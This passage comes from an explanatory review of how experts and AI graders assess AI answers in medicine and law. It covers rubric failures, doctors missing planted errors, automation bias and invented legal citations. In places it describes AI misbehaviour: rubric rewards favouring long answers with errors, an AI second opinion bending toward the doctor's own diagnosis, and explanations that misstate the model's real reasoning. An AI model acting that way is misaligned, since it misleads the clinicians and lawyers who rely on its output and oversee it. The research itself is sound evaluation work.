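The physician term measures how lenient a reviewer is in general, and the criterion term measures how easy a criterion is to meet. The physician term explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion term 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, meaning that physicians react differently to particular cases and that the same physician may judge differently on another day.

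This interpretation overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose physicians check 100 answers for advice to call an ambulance, 50 of the answers contain it, and every physician judges all 100 correctly. The physicians agree completely, but all of the variance still falls in the remainder, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains why some answers pass and others fail.

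The split rate allows a rough correction. With two reviewers per case, the variance from disagreement is half the split rate, or about 0.11 of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 62% of the total, including the 2.4% from leniency. By this estimate, about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement, and the other 22 are real differences in quality between answers.

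Another part of the analysis avoids the problem by examining which cases split the reviewers. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in splits, and no two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in their split rates. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a benchmark's makers would barely reduce disagreement by dismissing unusually strict or lenient reviewers.

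Missing information mattered more. For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already recorded what kind of uncertainty the question involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Reviewers split (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0 |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that reviewers would disagree by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so the study found no effect but can't rule out a small one. This is probably because doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should include that uncertainty, but may each assume something different when a question leaves out whether the patient is pregnant.

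The comparison doesn't prove that missing context caused the splits, because context wasn't randomly assigned to questions. Questions that lack context may also attract criteria that are harder to judge. Reviewers split on 30.0% of cases about whether a model should have asked for more information, the highest rate of any group.

### Clinical errors that leave the score unchanged

Agreement figures do not show whether a score falls when an answer becomes dangerous. Farrow, Li and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting single errors in otherwise unchanged answers.

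OpenAI's o3 answered questions from the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. For each answer, two models identified which of 13 types of error could fit, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. Another model then inserted one error. A program checked that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and an AI judge checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with each benchmark's own rubric and grader.

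Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. They disagreed mostly about invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and needless referrals to emergency care, all errors that may not change the main treatment.

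Farrow and colleagues measured how well a rubric told the two versions apart with this formula:

discrimination = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

A win means the original scored higher than the version with the error. A perfect rubric would reach 1, and one that could not distinguish them would reach 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.599, almost the same result a rubric would get if the original won 30% of the time, tied 60% and lost 10%. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. Its rubrics average 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample.

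Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks because an error affects the score only if a criterion covers it. Suppose a rubric for a headache gives points for recommending paracetamol and for advising a visit to the doctor if the pain persists. An answer that does both but recommends a hundred times the safe dose still meets both criteria. To catch such errors, the rubric's author would have to anticipate every drug a model might mention and list the correct dose for each. The author would also have to list correct thresholds to catch errors such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Choosing the wrong treatment or failing to send a patient to hospital is easier to anticipate because it usually concerns the main point of the question.

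Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although the clinical reviewers agreed unanimously that these errors mattered. The original won most of the pairs for only three of the 13 types of error.

An experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers from another dataset supports this explanation. Farrow and colleagues scored them with very detailed rubrics, in which 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. Removing those criteria lowered discrimination on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

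Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the grader find errors. It caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But the added criteria also caused false alarms, such as flagging real studies as invented, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. Checking claims against search results caught some of the missed errors.

Some of the ties in this experiment were appropriate, because the reviewers judged that roughly a fifth of the planted errors would not change the patient's care. Planted errors may also differ from the errors models make on their own. HealthBench can still show which models more often include what physicians want to see, but a model that gave a dangerous dose in one in twenty answers could score almost the same as one that never did.

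The gap matters even more when developers use rubric scores as rewards in training. A rubric may add points for an extra piece of advice but deduct none for a wrong dose, so training can favour long answers with mistakes in them. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Rating the harm of each action

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a benchmark that scores the actions an answer recommends or leaves out. The researchers based its 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, rewriting them to protect patients' privacy. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling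 the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a slower infusion with drugs to dampen the reaction.

Eight AI models suggested good and bad actions for every case, and physicians merged the suggestions into a list of 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Omitting an action rated 7 or more counts as a harm, as does recommending one rated 3 or less. The harm is severe if the omitted action was rated 9 or the recommended action was rated 1. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable.

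The mid-2026 version covers 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, the answers carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, whereas the general models did better in the NYU comparison. For patients' own questions, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier study of four models that judged 5% to 13% of their answers unsafe.

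NOHARM's physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. This is a far higher rate than HealthBench's, but it uses a generous definition of agreement, under which three ratings agree if they lie within two points of one another. Physicians who all thought an action necessary but picked 7, 8 or 9 at random would always meet this definition, although a 7 means that omitting the action does mild harm and a 9 severe harm. Wu and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The figure also excludes the debatable actions, where disagreement is presumably most common. A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the case and its recommendations, which would have removed some contested cases.

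The harm rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed an answer as a complete plan. The grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, which inflates the number of omissions. But it gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose, so it may penalize some dosing errors too lightly. The list of actions came from eight AI models. If all eight overlooked a necessary step, it may be missing from the rubric, and no system would lose points for omitting it.

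*No-Harm-Jury*, a paper from November 2026, proposes replacing the physicians with a panel of AI models so that harm ratings can cover many more answers. The models on such a panel could all miss the same harms. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### How far lawyers agree

Lawyers disagree even about simpler questions than the quality of advice, such as whether a document is relevant. In US litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and lawyers may review millions of documents to find them. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two teams re-examine a sample of 5,000 documents from a review by 225 attorneys. Of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant, both teams marked only about 28%. By the same measure, each team's overlap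 with the original attorneys was about 16%. Agreement over all documents was much higher because each group rejected most of them, but the relevant documents are the ones that matter to a client.

Graders also disagree widely about legal essays. In German law examinations, students solve a case by stating the rule, defining its terms, applying them to the facts and drawing a conclusion. In a 2024 study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked 15 beginners' papers from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The gap between the lowest and highest mark for the same paper averaged 6.47 points, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the paper's average.

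In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers marked each of 45 case solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The lowest and highest marks differed by an average of 5.2 points, or 23.9 on the underlying 100-point scale. Nagl and colleagues consider this comparable to Hufeld's result, but Hufeld's 23 graders were much more likely to include an extreme marker than a group of three. If the marks follow a bell curve, the two gaps imply standard deviations of about 1.7 points for Hufeld's graders and 3.1 for BenGER's, so the BenGER reviewers would have disagreed nearly twice as much, perhaps because their cases were harder.

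The reviewers' averaged marks had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 would mean that another panel would give the same marks. A single reviewer's mark is much less reliable, and the typical gap of five points can easily decide whether an answer passes.

More detailed rubrics may reduce the spread, as they improved discrimination in medicine. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has about 12,500 rubric items for 850 questions on Chinese law. In one example, a couple divorce on paper to qualify for a flat, continue to live together and then dispute a lottery win. An AI grader gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with it. The score was lower partly because the answer omitted one of the statutory provisions on dividing shared property and challenged a receipt only for fraud, without considering whether it rested on a major misunderstanding. This single example was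 chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the rubric improves a mark.

### Bias in AI graders

An AI grader may prefer answers that resemble its own, as GPT-5.5 did in OpenEvidence's study. Researchers can look for this bias by changing the grader and checking whether the ranking changes. When Wu and colleagues substituted graders from Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's models still scored highest among the general models. Farrow and colleagues also regraded 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. Ties remained the most common result, so the missed errors were mainly due to the rubrics. The graders differed more on vague criteria, which require them to use their own medical knowledge.

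The grader in NOHARM has a narrower task. Physicians have already rated each action, so the grader only has to determine whether the answer recommends it. On 1,410 such decisions, the grader's average kappa with three physicians was 0.804, slightly higher than the physicians' 0.784 with one another. This kappa includes credit for near misses, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rough 0.36 for HealthBench. But the difference is large enough to suggest that people and models agree much more easily on what an answer recommends than on whether it is good enough.

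BenGER's main AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, marks the reasoning itself, which is harder. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. On average it was as strict as the reviewers, but its mark for a given answer typically differed from theirs by 10.8 points out of 100.

The grader did worse on AI-written solutions, where the correlation was 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also tested, for each of five human reviewers, whether the grader matched the other reviewers at least as well as that person did. It did so for three of the five on human-written solutions and for none on AI-written ones. All six AI graders they tried were weaker on AI-written solutions. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample contained only 15 of these solutions, and correlations fall if answers are of similar quality. But the benchmark is meant for marking AI answers,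 so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

The six graders ranked the systems in nearly the same order (rank correlations with the main grader were at least 0.92). This agreement makes bias towards one company's models less likely, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, because graders that miss the same errors would also agree. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted flaws in good answers and AI graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

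### Noise or several acceptable answers?

Expert disagreement can be read as noise that clearer questions and more careful reviewers would reduce. The effect of missing context supports this reading. When two physicians imagine different patients, they are in effect answering different questions, so their disagreement does not show that the original question has two correct answers.

However, better questions would remove only some of the disagreement. If the cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had split reviewers as rarely as those with no uncertainty, the overall split rate in that sample would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%. This would have removed about three in ten splits, assuming that the missing information caused the difference.

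Adding the missing facts to every question would also make a test less realistic, because patients and clients often leave out important facts. Shi and colleagues deliberately omit a decisive fact from some of their legal questions and award points for asking about it. A medical test could do the same if its rubric specifies which fact the model should ask for.

Experts may also disagree because several answers are acceptable. HealthBench calls disagreement "inherent in the exercise", since physicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how they think a doctor should talk to a patient. Nagl and colleagues likewise treat the marks for a legal essay as a range of plausible expert judgements. NOHARM's rubric allows for some of this disagreement by listing equivalent treatments as alternatives and giving debatable actions no harm rating.

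This reading is more convincing for a choice, such as whether to order a scan now or wait a week, than for a fact, such as a maximum dose or the current status of a court judgment. If a rubric accepted both answers to a factual question, it would probably hide an error.

Having the same physicians judge the same cases twice would help show whether they disagree because their individual judgments are inconsistent or because they hold different, stable views. Nobody did this for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians changed their minds that often, averaging the verdicts of more reviewers would remove much of the disagreement. If they kept their verdicts after hearing each other's reasons, and no available fact could settle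 the matter, the rubric should accept both answers.

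## Do professionals catch errors in AI output?

Experts grade benchmarks using written criteria, and researchers can compare their verdicts. In everyday use, a single doctor or lawyer reads an AI answer and decides whether to act on it. Regulators rely on this check. In April 2024 the US Federation of State Medical Boards declared the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) asks whether doctors can still do the checking this policy assumes.

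### How many errors clinicians find

In September 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, during simulated patient encounters. Ashoo reports that the clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians found none. The group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Experienced doctors might find more.

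A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. A clinician who flagged 15.8% of all statements at random would find the same share of the hallucinations. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a German experiment that measured doctors' responses to both true and false claims. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on the accurate abstracts in 31 of 40 cases and on the false ones in 23 of 40.

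Yesil concludes that doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. That slightly overstates the problem, since they accepted 58% of the false abstracts and 78% of the true ones, but with only 80 ratings the gap could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it offers little protection. If one abstract in ten is false and doctors act on abstracts at these rates, 7.6% of the abstracts they act on will be false, compared with 10% if they acted on all of them.

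Doctors also miss errors in routine correspondence. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five noticed the missed ketoacidosis, and one doctor corrected all four drafts.

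*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, found that doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty replies drafted by AI. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The study had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made without AI.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial of clinician review in real care. Researchers randomised 153 patients in a children's emergency department to a discharge document that was either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an AI model and checked by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 cases. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, and their success at catching errors depended heavily on the type of error.

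| Error in the AI draft | Number found in the drafts | Number that clinicians removed or corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 |

A clinician who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom in a draft that the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it reads like ordinary medical text, and the clinician must check the original note to find it. A hospital that counted edits would have seen that clinicians changed 83% of the drafts and might have concluded that they were checking thoroughly.

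The missed errors did no obvious harm. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as serious, and families in both groups understood their instructions equally well. But with no serious errors in 58 drafts, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

### What wrong advice does to a diagnosis

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether doctors carry errors in AI advice into their own conclusions. They ran the trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Each physician could consult GPT-4o's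 recommendations as well as the usual medical resources, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received recommendations without errors, and the other received recommendations with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning.

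| | Error-free advice (%) | Errors in three of six cases (%) | Adjusted difference (percentage points, 95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9 | 73.3 | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5 | 76.1 | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

Averages over all six cases understate the effect of a single error, because only three cases had flawed advice. Across all six, the unadjusted gap between the two groups in correct first-choice diagnoses was 14.4 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 29 points, with roughly 62% of diagnoses correct instead of 90.5%. The effect was presumably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, because some physicians given that advice never consulted it.

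Both groups had AI help, so the trial compares good advice with partly bad advice and cannot show whether the second group would have done better without AI. Every participant had also taken the 20-hour course in AI, so the trial shows that training did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. It does not support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference, because the bias might have been larger without the course.

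Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken colleague or an outdated textbook can also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a human source. It is good evidence that physicians often fail to correct bad advice, but much weaker evidence that they trust a machine more than they would trust a person. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a warning about AI will not help a doctor who gives too much weight to every second opinion.

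In another trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and included a group that received no explanation from the AI. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Novices have less knowledge to help them resist a bad argument, so the harm may be smaller for qualified doctors.

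### Why errors get through

Readers often treat careless writing as a sign of careless work, which helps with some human authors but not with a language model, because it writes false claims as smoothly as true ones. In the German experiment, the physicians gave the false abstracts an average of 3.43 for grammar and the true ones 3.40. Their ratings for structure were just as close. Even their ratings for accuracy, 2.88 for the false abstracts and 3.15 for the true ones, did not differ significantly. Yesil reports that the physicians were more willing to act on abstracts they considered accurate and well structured, so they were relying on impressions that barely distinguished true abstracts from false ones.

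Lack of time is another plausible cause. Biro and colleagues suggest that overworked doctors readily adopt any technology that might lighten their workload. They also point out that most of the drafts in their study were sound, which may have made the doctors less watchful. If so, doctors will become less watchful as models improve and bad drafts become rarer. But haste can't explain everything, because the physicians in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and access to other resources, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

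A thorough check can also take as much effort as doing the work. Ashoo divides it into three steps. The doctor first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the information claimed, then judges whether the model has interpreted them correctly, including who took part in each study and how strong the evidence is. Finally, the doctor decides whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits the patient. The first step is simple, but the last can require the doctor to reconstruct the whole argument, because a model can summarise every study accurately and still combine them into a wrong recommendation. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians find this kind of error.

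C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that, even for texts as short as patient messages, doctors can need longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves. A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and used real replies to evaluate drafts from six AI systems, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts often introduced errors or unnecessary detail, and often failed to ask a relevant follow-up question.

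*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real patients, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened, possibly in part because they were checking less. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 80% of the doctors agreed the drafts reduced their mental workload, yet those same doctors missed most of the errors.

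A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, and Ashoo warns against treating the explanation as an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion. Reading the explanation may therefore not replace working out the reasons for a recommendation. Suppose a model recommends a drug because similar notes in its training data usually mention that drug, but cites the patient's kidney function as the reason. A doctor who confirms that the kidney function is normal has checked a relevant fact, but not what led the model to recommend the drug.

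### When the model is better than the reviewer

OpenAI had physicians try to improve AI answers when it developed *HealthBench*. The physicians improved answers from older models but could not raise the scores of answers from the newest models of the time.

This result may mean that the newer answers contained few mistakes a doctor could correct, or that the doctors failed to find them. We can't tell which from the score, because a physician who corrected a dangerous dose might have received no credit for it, as the experiment by Farrow and colleagues suggests.

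Some arithmetic shows why the same reviewer can improve one model's answers and worsen another's. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, d the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of right answers is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)d is greater than af, where a is the model's accuracy, d is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right answers the reviewer makes wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones raises accuracy to 81.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 92.8%. The break-even point for this reviewer is a model accuracy of about 91%.

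The German physicians would reach that point much sooner, when about 65% of the abstracts were true. They declined to act on 17 of the 40 false readings and 9 of the 40 true ones. At those rates, they would make more correct decisions by acting on every abstract if the share of true abstracts were any higher than that.

Hospitals may still have reason to keep review once a model passes that threshold, because the formula counts all mistakes equally. A missed blood clot can kill a patient, while a needless edit to a sound answer may only make it longer. In the example with the 95% model, review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a correct answer spoiled by review. A reviewer who corrects only dangerous errors would also have a lower f.

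A model with a high average score can also give some poor answers. *HealthBench* includes a score for the worst of 16 answers to the same question. For o3, one of OpenAI's stronger models in 2025, this score was a third lower than the average. A doctor who reads one answer doesn't know whether it is typical or the worst of 16.

A reviewer can also have information that the model lacks. The clinicians in the children's emergency department had seen the patients, and they removed most of the unsupported statements without needing to be better than the model at medicine in general. As models improve, asking a doctor whether an answer sounds right will become less useful, but asking them to check it against the patient's history or the dose on the current label should remain useful for longer, because they can consult something other than their own medical judgement.

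### What improves detection

It is often suggested that professionals form their own view before seeing the AI's. Studies in radiology have found that doctors who see an AI's reading first are drawn towards it, an effect called anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis.

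Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they consulted the AI afterward, and 85% when they consulted it first. The 3-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The group that consulted the AI first did 8.9 points better on final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

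This is evidence against a general rule that doctors should answer first, but the trial does not settle whether answering first helps them catch errors. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors. The AI scored 87% by itself, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. Answering first should help most when the AI is wrong, and an average over mostly good advice could hide that benefit.

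The trial also found anchoring in the other direction, with the AI apparently adapting its list of diagnoses to what the physician had typed. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had answered first, but in only 3% of those where the AI had answered first. A second opinion influenced in this way will tend to confirm a doctor's mistake. The obvious remedy is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's view, even if the doctor sees the analysis only later.

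The format of the advice may matter more than the order. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different format, with any errors left in.

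| Format of the advice | AI diagnosis correct (%) | Radiologists' gain over the control group (points) | Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists followed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25.0 to 30.6 |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65 (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63.3 to 80.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

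Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors recognise errors. It could do so even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the overall gain suggests. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the advantage was not significant in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The step-by-step advice was also wrong in only 4 of the 20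 cases. The harm from the lists is easier to see. A list of five options can suggest that nothing else is possible, so a radiologist may stop looking for others.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) follows up the trial in Pakistan and is the most direct test of a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the design matched the earlier trial's, but both groups received the flawed advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation. To produce each rating, the researchers averaged the ratings of three AI models from different families.

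The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues gave the same physicians both a general accuracy figure and a signal for each case, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The signals for each case seem more likely to have raised the scores, because a doctor cannot tell from a general figure which recommendation to doubt.

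The planted errors probably made the signals look more reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. But AI models from different companies often share the errors they make on their own, as Kohli found with nine judges, and a shared error would receive a green signal. The doctor might then trust the wrong advice more than if there had been no signal. A trial that used the models' own errors would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

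The best-supported measure is therefore a specific warning about a specific recommendation, though only one trial, which used written cases, supports it. The evidence for answering first is mixed, and the evidence for detailed reasoning rests on very few wrong diagnoses. For errors like the misread abbreviations, a simpler change might help more. Software could show each expansion beside the original abbreviation so that the clinician doesn't have to search the notes for it.

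### Lawyers reading AI drafts

The participants in all these experiments were clinicians or medical students, so the detection rates do not apply directly to lawyers. Legal work differs in ways that could raise or lower them. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a cited case exists, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI text without checking it. In litigation, the other side has a strong motive to find mistakes, but an opponent seldom reads a private memo or a draft contract before the client acts.

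But the causes of missed errors apply to both professions. Suppose an AI memo from August 2026 still relies on *Humphrey's Executor* for the FTC. A lawyer who opens the case will find that the memo describes the holding correctly, and nothing in the memo's wording will suggest a problem. The lawyer will find the mistake only by checking whether the case was later overruled, which the memo doesn't mention. This error is more like the abbreviations in the discharge documents than the invented symptoms, so lawyers may well detect invented cases far more often than real cases that no longer support the claim.

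A trial could test this by giving lawyers memos with planted errors of both kinds, then recording which errors they miss and which sound passages they wrongly change. One group should research the question without a memo, a comparison missing from the first trial in Pakistan. Another should receive the same flawed memo with a note that a junior colleague wrote it. If that group missed just as many errors, the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would hold for lawyers too, and firms would need to check memos written by people as carefully as those written by AI.

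## How can a legal answer be checked against the law?

A lawyer can check a doubtful claim more directly than a doctor can, because the authority that makes a legal claim true is a written text. Anyone with access to the text can compare the claim with it. A full check answers five questions, from easiest to hardest: whether the cited source exists, whether it contains the words quoted from it, whether it supports the claim, whether it is still good law, and whether it governs the case at hand.

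A checker who stops early will miss any error that only a later check would reveal. For example, the imagined August 2026 memo, which still relies on *Humphrey's Executor*, would pass the first three checks and fail the fourth.

### Invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in a Manhattan federal court, two lawyers filed a brief citing judgments that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Hicks (2026) recounts the case in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, an article for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

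Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases from around the world. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. In February, before most of this decline, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

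The decline is hard to interpret because the database counts court decisions, not filings. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so it misses false citations that nobody notices. The count would fall if models invented fewer cases or if their mistakes became harder to spot. There is some sign that mistakes are becoming harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

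Newer models may not always invent fewer cases. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 cases it cited. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false, meaning that the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate dropped to 1.23% for the GPT-4o versions of mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The experiment didn't include later models, so it can't show whether they caused the decline of 2026. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each document took longer to check.

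Finding an invented case is the easiest of the five checks. A US citation such as "276 F.3d 659" gives the volume, the series of reports and the first page, so a program can look it up. The Free Law Project's free service compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener, its database of judgments.

A simple text search is less reliable, because judges often repeat an invented citation when they reprimand the person who filed it. Unless the database marks the citation, someone who searches for it might find the judge's real decision and conclude that the cited case exists too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the commercial databases mark invented citations.

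### Real cases with invented words

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that cited only genuine authorities. In it, a court-appointed lawyer challenged a sentence that the trial judge had increased because of the defendant's leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw.

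The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them, or in any other relevant authority they could locate. The brief also misstated two of the court's own decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court had set an increase aside, but only because of how participants were counted, which was irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The brief also claimed there was no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed anyone, but he had conceded that he did.

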